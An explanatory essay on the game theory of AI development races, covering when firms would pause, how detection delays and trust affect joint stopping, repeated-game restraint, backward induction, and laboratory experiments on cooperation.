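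Asked at Davos whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Transformer calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take such remarks to mean that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did, which makes the problem one of coordination. They also quote Amodei saying "I would prefer that", but he was responding to a suggestion of a slightly slower pace, not a pause. Their model shows when each description is right.

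### A race that either firm can leave

Two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year (taking a year as the unit of time), and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 25 percent. Firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, so if both stop now, each firm's future profits are worth 10 times its current annual profit. The table also gives the values of the other outcomes, assuming that each firm either stops now or never stops. The example uses a disaster rate of 100 percent a year, which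 means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. The first row applies the same formulas to a lower disaster rate.

| Disaster rate | Both stop | Lone racer | Lone stopper | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **45 percent a year** | 10 | 20 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| **100 percent a year** | 10 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 1.18 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. The dividing line between them is a disaster rate of 50 percent, where a little more progress raises a firm's profits exactly as fast as it puts them at risk. At disaster rates below 25 percent, both firms gain if both keep going.

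### Where the race ends if both firms can see

Suppose the disaster rate starts at 10 percent a year and grows by half with each year of development, reaching 50 percent after about four years. Suppose also that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. Then the race ends within four years.

To see why, suppose one firm stops at that point while its rival is still racing. The rival would risk more than it gained by going further, so it would stop too. Each firm can work this out about the other, so each knows that its own stop would end the race and the danger. If it kept going instead, the extra profit wouldn't be worth the risk even in the best case, where its rival stopped.

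In general, the race can't end before the point at which a monopolist would stop, or go beyond the point at which a firm would stop if it thought its rival would stay where it was forever. In this example the two points are the same. They differ when firms compete for market share, because a firm gains more by pulling ahead of a close rival than of a distant one. For one set of numbers that Fudenberg and Koh use for such a contest, their formulas give a lower limit of 1.9 years and an upper limit of 3.5.

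Even with perfect information, the firms stop later than they would like. In the four-year example, each would do best if both stopped after 2.3 years, when the disaster rate reaches 25 percent. The total chance of disaster would then be 31 percent instead of 63 percent. From that point until they actually stop, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their advisors recommend racing.

The result also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If the finished technology stayed as dangerous as it was when the firms stopped, stopping would only keep the risk from growing. Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit for this case too, but in the four-year example their formula gives no limit, and neither firm would ever stop.

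### When news of a stop travels slowly

Suppose the disaster rate is a constant 100 percent a year, as in the second row of the table, and a firm takes a random amount of time to notice that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices and stops too.

Stopping first is worth 9.1 if the average delay is a month, 4.7 if it is a year, and 1.18 if it is 15 years. A firm also gets 1.18 if both race forever, so with a delay longer than 15 years, racing forever can be an equilibrium. An advisor who expects the rival to race until it sees proof of a stop then recommends racing, the rival's advisor does the same, and disaster is certain.

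If the rival takes 15 years to notice, disaster strikes first 15 times out of 16. Stopping still breaks even because a joint stop is worth so much more than a joint race. When the technology is less dangerous, there is less to gain by stopping, so the rival has to notice sooner. At a disaster rate of 60 percent, the longest workable delay is 7 years.

If the delay is shorter than 15 years, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would rather stop second. With an average delay of one year, a firm that stops first gets 4.7, while a rival that keeps racing until it notices the first has stopped gets 6.9. Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

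The standoff is short when news travels fast. With an average delay of a month, the second firm to stop gets only about 0.5 more than the first, and each firm loses about 0.6 for every month that both keep racing, so neither has much reason to hold out longer than the delay. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

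Two firms that are known to be rational could avoid the standoff by stopping at the same agreed moment. Each would get 10, and neither would gain by waiting to see whether the other had stopped. This is an equilibrium however long it takes each firm to detect that the other has stopped, so the right advice depends on whether the firms expect each other to stop at that moment or to wait for proof.

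If firms can reverse a pause, one of them can also break it in secret. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms speed up and slow down at will and hide their progress until they release a new system, so a firm can race while its rival keeps to a safe pace. If the safe pace is half of full speed and firms can hide their work for six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival can respond. When the risk is low, firms can't sustain a joint safe pace, however short the delay in detecting cheating. When the risk is high, they can sustain one whatever the delay. In between, the delay has to be below some limit. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay.

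### When the rival may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival might be a firm that never stops, whatever it sees. Take the same race, with a disaster rate of 100 percent a year, and suppose each firm thinks there is only one chance in twelve that the other is rational. It has four main options:

- **Stop together:** it stops at an agreed moment, when a rational rival would stop too.
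- **Wait for proof:** it lets the agreed moment pass and races until it sees that its rival has stopped.
- **Stop first:** it stops when even a rational rival would race until it noticed.
- **Race forever:** it never stops, and neither does its rival.

The table gives the average payoff from each, using Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
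|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| **1 year** | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| **3 months** | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.32 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, stopping together is better than waiting for proof, so two rational firms can both stop at the agreed moment. But stopping first is worse than racing forever, so if each expects the other to race, both will race.

With a one-year delay, waiting for proof becomes the better choice, and an agreement to stop together fails because each firm would let the other stop first. Neither firm gains by stopping first, as before. Every equilibrium is now a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational.

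With a three-month delay, waiting for proof is still more tempting, but a rational firm would now rather stop first than race forever. A rational rival would then follow.

Faster news therefore does harm at first and helps only once it is fast enough. It reduces both the loss from waiting and the risk of stopping first. In this example, as the delay shortens, the smaller loss from waiting makes the joint stop fail well before the lower risk makes stopping alone worthwhile. Disaster is certain for any average delay between about seven months and a little over two years.

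More confidence in the rival has no such drawback. If the average delay is two years, disaster is certain when each firm thinks the other is less than 9 percent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, stopping first is better than racing forever, which limits how often two rational firms can race forever. The limit is 71 percent of the time at 20 percent confidence and 4 percent of the time at 50 percent confidence.

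These percentages are low because the race in this example is so dangerous that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a lot. Still, if firms are less than about 5 percent confident in each other, they race forever no matter how fast the news travels.

### Why private messages may not be enough

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know how dangerous the technology is, and each knows that the other knows. If only one firm knows at first, reaching that point may be surprisingly hard. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, shows that two players can each know the facts, know that the other knows them, and so on for many layers, yet be in a very different position from players with common knowledge.

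Rubinstein's argument can be retold with two firms whose technology is probably safe. If it is safe, each firm races regardless of what the other does. If it is dangerous, they face the stag hunt described earlier, where a firm should hold back only if there is more than a 2/3 chance that its rival will too.

Only the first firm can test the technology. If it finds a danger, its computer automatically emails a warning to the second firm's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. The first computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each firm sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

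1. If the second firm receives no warning, it concludes that the technology is almost certainly safe, so it races.
2. Suppose the first firm finds a danger and gets no reply. Either its warning or the reply got lost. The warning is slightly more likely to be the lost message, because the reply could get lost only if the warning had arrived. So the chance that the second firm knows about the danger is just under one half. That is less than 2/3, and the first firm races.
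3. Suppose the second firm receives the warning and replies, but hears nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that its reply got lost. In that case the first firm is in the position described in step 2 and races, so the second firm races too.

The same reasoning applies at every later step, so both firms race even if fifty messages get through. They race although both know that the technology is dangerous and would prefer to hold back together.

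*Faulty Communication* finds that the problem remains when messages have more realistic timing, and when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet at once. It may also remain when players choose whether to send messages, instead of leaving it to their computers.

The argument works only if the stag hunt is demanding. If a firm were willing to hold back when its rival was only 1/9 likely to do the same, as in Katzke and Futerman's first example, a single warning could be enough. The first firm would hold back without waiting for a reply, since the second firm had almost an even chance of having received the warning. Knowing this, the second firm would hold back once the warning arrived. The argument also assumes that people reason through every step, but after fifty confirmations many would probably trust each other.

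If the first firm instead announced its test result at a meeting both firms attended, the danger would be common knowledge. Joint restraint would then be an equilibrium even in the demanding version. Joint racing would also be an equilibrium, so each firm would still need a reason to expect the other to hold back.

### What an advisor can add

An advisor can help in a stag hunt by supplying proof that the rival has stopped. In the table of payoffs for the two disaster rates, a firm with this proof should stop too if the rate is 100 percent, because stopping is worth 10 and racing on is worth 1.67. At 45 percent, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm with the same proof should still race on because doing so is worth 20.

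A firm that plans to stop first also wants its rival to find out quickly. If both firms are known to be rational, cutting the average detection delay from a year to a month raises the value of stopping first from 4.7 to 9.1. A loyal advisor might therefore recommend letting inspectors in, even if the rival offered nothing in return. But when the firms distrust each other, the advisor may also need evidence about what kind of rival the firm faces. With a one-year delay, raising each firm's confidence in the other from one in twelve to one in four is enough to make stopping together an equilibrium again.

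Advisors can also make their recommendations public. If each firm's advisor privately recommends stopping at noon on Friday, neither firm knows whether the other has received the same advice. Announcing the date to both firms together gives each some reason to expect the other to stop. With a one-year delay, a firm that is sure its rival will stop on Friday does better by stopping too, which gets it 10, than by waiting for proof, which gets it 6.9.

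## Repeated play, short horizons and visible endings

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a loyal advisor recommends racing even with proof that the rival will hold back. But AI companies face the same choice with each new model, and each can respond to what the other did last time. If they expect enough future rounds, the advisor can recommend restraint even with the original payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, because its principal would lose more in later rounds than it gains by racing now.

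### How long the future has to be

Suppose two firms play the basic game repeatedly, with a fixed probability *δ* (the continuation probability) that another round follows each one. Suppose the rival plays grim trigger: it shows restraint until someone races, and from then on it always races.

A firm that always restrains gets 2 in every round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − *δ*), so it can expect 2/(1 − *δ*) in total. A firm that races now gets 3 once and then 1 in each later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good if

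2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to

*δ* ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is what a firm gains by racing alone for one round, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once its rival races too. If *δ* is 0.8, restraint is worth 10 and racing 7, but if *δ* is 0.25, restraint is worth 2.67 and racing 3.33.

When *δ* is at least 1/2, grim trigger on both sides is a Nash equilibrium, so the firms can sustain restraint without a court or concern for each other. But racing in every round is also an equilibrium, however large *δ* is. The repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore resembles a stag hunt, and the advisor has to forecast what kind of rival the firm faces. Suppose the rival follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always races. If the firm follows grim trigger against a rival that always races, it loses 1 in the first round. Given this loss and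 the gain from mutual restraint, the advisor recommends grim trigger if *p* is above (1 − *δ*)/*δ*. This threshold falls as the expected future lengthens, from 67 percent when *δ* is 0.6 to 25 percent when it is 0.8 and 11 percent when it is 0.9.

### When both firms know the last round

Suppose both firms know they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round ten, so both advisors recommend racing in it. In round nine, both firms know they will race in round ten whatever they do now. Neither can reward restraint or punish racing, so both advisors recommend racing in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. The firms race from the start and earn 10 each, when they could have earned 20.

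A random ending with the same expected length leaves the firms no known last round from which to reason backward. If *δ* is always 0.9, they also expect ten rounds in total, but in every round they still expect nine more. If both play grim trigger, each can expect a total payoff of 20.

An uncertain ending does not always protect restraint in this way. Suppose the game is equally likely to end after any round from one to ten. If the firms reach round ten, they will race, so if they reach round nine, they will race then too. A last possible round is enough to start this argument, even if the game will probably end sooner. A foreseeable drop in *δ* has the same effect. If both firms know that *δ* will fall from 0.9 to 0.4 in round ten and stay there, they will race from round ten onward, so they have no reason to show restraint in round nine.

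Backward induction also requires each firm to be confident that the other will reason all the way back to the first round. Against a rival that would follow grim trigger for all ten rounds, the best plan is to restrain for nine rounds and race in the last, which earns 21, compared with 12 for racing from the start.

### Random and fixed endings in the laboratory

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether people play differently when a game ends at random than when they know which round is the last. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether play continued, with the probability of continuing, *δ*, set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, students knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds, which matched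 the average lengths of the random games. No student met the same partner in more than one game.

With random endings, students cooperated 9 percent of the time when *δ* was 0, 27 percent when it was 1/2 and 37 percent when it was 3/4. Longer games might encourage cooperation for other reasons, so it helps to compare them with games of fixed length. In the first round, 46 percent cooperated if the game had a random ending and an expected length of four rounds, compared with 35 percent if it had exactly four. In the fourth round, the figures were 35 percent and 11 percent, so students who knew they were in the last round cooperated about as rarely as students who met only once.

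Dal Bó also used two similar sets of payoffs with different thresholds for grim trigger, which are *δ* = 0.54 and *δ* = 0.45 by the formula above. When *δ* was 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the higher threshold and 19 percent with the lower one.

Even 19 percent is low for an outcome the players could have sustained. One likely reason is that, with those payoffs, following grim trigger beat constant defection only if a student was at least 87.5 percent sure that the partner was following it too. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave players more experience, with 23 to 77 repeated games each. Cooperation fell to low levels when it couldn't be an equilibrium, and it didn't reliably emerge even when it could be one. An advisor who finds that *δ* is above the threshold has therefore shown that restraint might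 be the better choice, but still has to judge how likely the rival is to cooperate.

### How restraint unravels with experience

People who don't reason all the way back from a known last round may still learn to defect by playing many games. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play 20 or 30 games with a fixed length of four or eight rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the "difficult" version, a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator 5. In the "easy" version, the lone defector got 63 and the lone cooperator 22.

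The second column of the table, calculated with their formula, shows how sure a player must be that the other is following grim trigger before doing the same beats constant defection. The other columns show how many players cooperated.

| | Confidence needed | First round, games 1–15 | First round, games 16–30 | Last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difficult, 4 rounds** | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
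| **Difficult, 8 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| **Easy, 4 rounds** | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| **Easy, 8 rounds** | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Extra rounds seem to increase cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, rather than by adding steps of backward induction. To test this, Embrey and colleagues chose payoffs so that players needed the same confidence in their partner's cooperation in a difficult eight-round game as in an easy four-round game. Players began by cooperating about equally often in both.

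With experience, most players settled on a simple plan to cooperate until a chosen round, as long as the other player did too, and then defect. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round seven is to defect from round six, so players had a reason to keep choosing an earlier round. In the easy eight-round game, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier with every ten games.

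This is very slow backward induction. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and used the models to simulate many more games. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation remained after 1,000 games, although it was still declining. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10 percent. The decline may stop, however. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection moved to earlier rounds for about a week and then stabilized, apparently because roughly 40 percent of the players were persistent cooperators.

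AI companies won't get to run the same race thirty times, but a capable advisor might not need the practice. Before the first game, it could tell its principal to defect one round before the rival plans to. If the rival's advisor did the same, restraint could unravel much faster than it did among these students.

### How AI changes the calculation

In a technology race, the length of a round is how long it takes a firm to notice that its rival has started racing and to respond. Call this lag *D*. Let *H* be the expected time until one side gains a decisive lead, after which no response matters. If such a lead is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance that a firm can still respond in time is

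*δ* = exp(−*D*/*H*).

The last column of the table shows the highest per-round payoff from racing alone at which restraint is still an equilibrium, with the other payoffs unchanged. In the basic game, racing alone has a payoff of 3.

| Reaction lag, *D* | Time to a decisive lead, *H* | Continuation probability, *δ* | Highest payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 24 months | 0.88 | 9.5 |
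| **3 months** | 3 months | 0.37 | 2.6 |
| **Half a month** | 3 months | 0.85 | 7.5 |

With a lag of three months and a horizon of two years, the firms can easily sustain restraint. If faster AI progress shortens the horizon to three months, *δ* drops below 1/2 and both advisors recommend racing. If the firms then cut the lag to half a month, perhaps by using AI to monitor each other's computing or by admitting outside evaluators, *δ* returns almost to its old level.

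Only the ratio of the lag *D* to the horizon *H* matters. In the basic game, cooperation requires a horizon at least 1.44 times the lag. If AI speeds up development and monitoring by the same factor, *δ* doesn't change. It falls if development speeds up much more than companies' monitoring of each other, which seems quite possible while they keep their newest systems private.

A short lag also helps when the firms know the end date. A firm has less to gain by racing first when its rival will soon follow. Embrey and colleagues cite work by Daniel Friedman and Ryan Oprea, who concluded that backward induction loses its force when players can react quickly.

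A larger final prize makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that racing alone gives a firm a better chance of winning the whole race, which raises the payoff from 3 to 6. Restraint then requires *δ* to be at least (6 − 2)/(6 − 1) = 0.8. If the payoff is 11, *δ* must be at least 0.9, and even a three-month lag with a two-year horizon doesn't make it that high.

Grim trigger also depends on the rival being able to take away what the defector gained. In the basic game, a firm that races alone goes back to earning 1 per round as soon as its rival responds. If it kept part of its lead and earned 1.5 per round, the continuation probability *δ* would have to be at least 0.67 to sustain restraint. If it kept enough of its lead to earn 2 per round, the rival's response would not punish it, and restraint could be sustained only if the game were certain to continue.

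### Is the end of the AI race visible?

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research suggest what a visible ending might look like. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported little further change.

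Their view shifted sharply in November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

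Suppose the first company to reach this point gains a decisive lead. If the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any moment, Kokotajlo's August forecast implies an *H* of about 41 months. If "likely" in 2027 means a two-thirds chance, the November forecast implies about 12 months. With a reaction lag of three months, *δ* falls from 0.93 to 0.78. That is still well above 1/2, so the new forecast alone wouldn't end restraint in the basic game. But the highest payoff from racing alone at which restraint can hold falls from about 15 to about 5.5.

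Assuming a constant chance probably makes this too optimistic. If companies became sure that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2027, they could reason backward from that date. With a three-month lag, they could reason backward even without being completely sure, as long as they foresaw that *H* would drop below 4.3 months and stay there.

No end date for the AI race is common knowledge yet. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions ranging from Paul Christiano, who thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that there are many skeptics. This disagreement protects restraint only to a limited extent. If one company is convinced that the race will end in 2027, its advisor will recommend racing before then. A rival that expects the race to last until 2030, but knows what the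 first company believes, has a reason to race even sooner.

An honest forecast can therefore start a race. If two firms are holding back because both think a decisive lead is two years away, and their advisors correctly tell them it is three months away, both will race unless they can also shorten the lag. An honest forecast would also help firms that were racing because they wrongly thought a decisive lead was near, though they would still need a reason to trust each other.

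The end date also depends partly on what the companies do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In Gan's scenario, described earlier, a common rule stretches the transition to superhuman AI from 18 months to 69. Using those figures for *H*, with a three-month lag, raises *δ* from 0.85 to 0.96. An agreement to slow down would delay the end date, which would help make the agreement worth keeping.

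### A laboratory race with an uncertain end

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han combined many of these elements in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

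Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which could wipe out the earnings of a player who won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The prize made a small lead very tempting. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 60 percent. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once and the other doesn't respond, the one who chose Unsafe wins the whole prize with a risk of less than 7 percent and has an expected payoff of about 103. A rival could draw level by copying the move in the next round, but from the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

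After the first round, players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether their group's maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 percent. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose it 64 percent of the time. Players who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

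The similarity between the 60 and 90 percent groups is surprising because the difference in risk changes the equilibrium. The researchers compared four simple strategies, including one that starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. If both players follow that strategy, they are in equilibrium when the maximum risk is 90 percent but not when it is 60 percent. Dal Bó's students responded to a much subtler difference in payoffs, although they played a simpler game.

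The rival's behavior predicted players' choices better. In a regression that also accounted for a player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that people race in response to a rival's racing. However, the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that it doesn't establish cause and effect.

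The evidence for the claim in the experiment's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for how each player had started.

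## Cooperation that depends on imperfect reasoning

When two firms know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, backward induction leads both to defect from the start. People often cooperate anyway. In the easiest of the fixed-length games that Embrey and colleagues ran, 88 percent of experienced players cooperated in the first round. Players may overlook small gains, doubt that their rival will reason back from the last round, or be unable to carry out the plan that earns the most. If cooperation depends on such imperfections, flawless advice might end it.

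### Gains too small to notice

Suppose the two firms play the basic game for exactly 50 rounds and both follow grim trigger, so each earns 100. Either firm's best alternative is to restrain for 49 rounds and race in the last, which earns 101. A firm that doesn't bother with a gain of 1 percent will therefore restrain to the end.

Game theorists call this an approximate equilibrium, because no player can gain more than some small amount by changing only its own strategy. The economist Roy Radner applied the idea to cartels in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). If firms settle for nearly the best reply, a cartel can last for any given length of time, as long as the industry's life is long compared with the number of firms. If there are many firms and the industry's life is short, every approximate equilibrium is close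 to ordinary competition.

An advisor that points out the missing 1 percent starts to unravel the firms' cooperation. If both firms take the advice, both race in round 50 and earn 99. Racing from round 49 would now earn 100, so the next piece of advice also adds 1, as does every later one, a gain of 1 to 2 percent each time. But each time both firms start racing a round earlier, each earns 1 less. Once both race from round one, they earn 50 each, half of what they earned before the advice.

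How small a gain looks depends on when the firm considers it. Suppose a payoff loses a tenth of its value for every round the firm has to wait. The extra 1 from racing in round 50 is then worth only 0.006 in round one, but in round 50 it raises the firm's payoff from 2 to 3. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2002) shows that in a very similar game, constant defection is the only approximate equilibrium if players judge each gain at the moment they could take it and ignore only gains smaller than 1. So a firm that asks for a plan once, at the start, might restrain itself throughout, while a firm that consults its advisor before every round would not.

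### A small chance of a stubborn rival

Firms that never overlook a gain can still restrain for most of a long game if one of them might be less calculating than it seems. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that the second firm sees a small chance, *q*, that the first firm always plays tit-for-tat, restraining in the first round and then copying the second firm's last move. Otherwise the first firm is rational and selfish. Their argument can be restated for the two firms with *n* rounds left, with gains measured relative to the 1 per round that each firm gets when both race.

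1. If the first firm ever departs from tit-for-tat, it becomes common knowledge that it is rational, and both firms race from then on. Departing therefore gains it at most 2, since it gets 3 once instead of 1.
2. The second firm can restrain until the first firm races. This gains it 1 per round against a tit-for-tat player and loses it at most 1 against a rational firm, so it can expect to gain at least *qn* − 1.
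3. If the first firm keeps imitating tit-for-tat, it copies each of the second firm's moves one round later, so their total payoffs never differ by more than 3. It can therefore also expect to gain about *qn*, minus a constant.
4. When many rounds remain, this is much more than 2, so the first firm keeps up the imitation.

With these payoffs, by their formula, a rational first firm imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 8/*q* rounds remain. If *q* is 10 percent, the threshold is 82 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both firms then show restraint for at least the first 917, unless another equilibrium would make both better off than the one they are playing. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so restraint may last much longer.

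A simpler calculation shows how little doubt it takes to change the advice. Suppose the rival plays tit-for-tat with probability *q* and otherwise always races. Over 50 rounds, a firm that restrains until its rival races, but always races in the last round, earns 101 against tit-for-tat and 49 against constant racing. A firm that always races earns 52 and 50, respectively. A loyal advisor should therefore recommend restraint if *q* is above 2 percent.

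Restraint may survive even if the second firm's advisor finds out that the first firm is rational. If the first firm isn't sure that the second has learned this, it keeps up the imitation in the hope of fooling the second, which pretends to be fooled because it also profits. Kreps and colleagues show that the same thing happens if the first firm knows that the second knows, but the second isn't sure of this. Restraint unravels completely only when the first firm's rationality is common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* similarly proves that a very slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

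Two firms with excellent private advisors could therefore go on restraining for a long time. But if it were common knowledge that each firm always follows a flawless advisor, neither could pass for a tit-for-tat player, and both would race from the start. A loyal advisor might recommend that its firm keep rivals guessing about how it makes decisions. (In the race that either firm could leave, by contrast, confidence in the rival's rationality made it easier to stop.)

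Some doubts about the rival sustain restraint less reliably. Kreps and colleagues also consider firms that each see a small chance that the other prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Restraint can again last until near the end, but only if both firms have this doubt. Even then, constant racing is also an equilibrium.

The 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues assumes that players are unsure whether an opponent is a tit-for-tat player. Later work examined how such players could arise through evolution. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Cooperation could flourish for long periods before other strategies exploited and extinguished it. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, added rational players to an evolutionary model and derived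 the uncertainty that Kreps and colleagues had assumed. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model directly and found that it appears to predict behavior well.

### Plans that take too much memory

A firm might also see the gain from racing in the last round but be unable to carry out the plan. The mathematician Abraham Neyman studied this possibility in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). In his model, each player has to use an automaton, a simple machine with a limited number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the rival's move determines the next state.

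Grim trigger needs only two states, one for restraining and one for racing. Racing for the first time in round 50 takes 50 states, because the machine has to count the rounds. If neither firm's machine has more than 49 states, the latest either can start racing is round 49, which earns 100, no more than restraint does. Grim trigger on both sides is therefore an exact equilibrium, and it doesn't require either firm to overlook a gain or doubt that its rival is rational.

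Any advisor can count 50 rounds, but Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes a stronger result that also covers players who can count. In a long enough game, firms can get close to the payoff from full restraint even if their machines have far more states than there are rounds. The number of states can grow as the square, the cube, or any other fixed power of the number of rounds. Restraint is certain to fail only when the number of states is exponential in the number of rounds. In a 50-round game, a machine with about a quadrillion states could carry out any plan, and constant racing would again be the only equilibrium outcome.

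*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds language models could see and found that showing them more rounds reduced cooperation, though very unevenly. Three models that answered without step-by-step reasoning cooperated almost 100 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw no past rounds or 80. These results don't test Neyman's theory, because remembering past rounds isn't the same as counting down to a known end.

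### The traveler's dilemma

In 1994, the economist Kaushik Basu devised a game in which players who follow the standard theory earn far less than players who ignore it. In the game, which he describes in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, an airline has damaged two travelers' identical antiques. It asks each traveler to name a value between $2 and $100 without conferring. If they name the same amount, the airline pays both that amount. If they name different amounts, it pays both the lower one, adding $2 for the traveler who named it and subtracting $2 for the other.

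Two travelers who both name $100 get $100 each. But the best reply to $100 is $99, which earns $101. The best reply to $99 is $98, and so on down to $2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name $2 and get $2.

Few people play this way, even among experts. In 2002, 51 members of the Game Theory Society played the game for a chance at real money. Of the 45 who chose a single number, three chose 2, ten chose 100 and 23 chose something from 95 to 99. The most successful player averaged $85. Naming $2, the theoretical answer, can never earn more than $4, so an advisor that recommended it would have cost its principal more than $80 per game compared with the winner.

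A loyal advisor who knows that the rival reasons imperfectly should recommend the best reply to what that rival will probably do. If the rival is equally likely to name any amount from $95 to $100, the best recommendation is $96 or $97, each of which earns $96.83 on average. Basu thinks we need a new kind of reasoning to explain why two ruthless, intelligent players would name high numbers. Brandenburger replied in *Traveler's Dilemma and a new kind of formal reasoning in game theory* that newer approaches to game theory often yield the intuitive answer. An advisor who can predict an ordinary rival's behavior doesn't need to settle this debate.

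Now suppose both travelers have such advisors. If each advisor expects an ordinary rival, both might recommend $96, and each traveler gets $96. But if each advisor foresees the other's recommendation, it will undercut $96 with $95, then $95 with $94, and so on. The recommendations are best replies to each other only when both are $2, so each traveler ends up with $94 less when both advisors predict their rivals better.

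Current AI models may already be this kind of rival. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models almost always defected in a set of dilemmas that included a small version of the game, with amounts from $2 to $5. Against a player that names $2, naming $5 earns nothing and naming $2 earns $2, so the theoretical answer of $2 is good advice here.

The size of the bonus also affects how people play, even though it doesn't change the equilibrium. Monica Capra and three colleagues at the University of Virginia let students name amounts from 80 to 200 cents. The average was 180 cents with a bonus of 5 cents and 120 cents with a bonus of 80 cents. When students played repeatedly, their choices fell toward 80 if the bonus was large but rose toward 200 if it was small.

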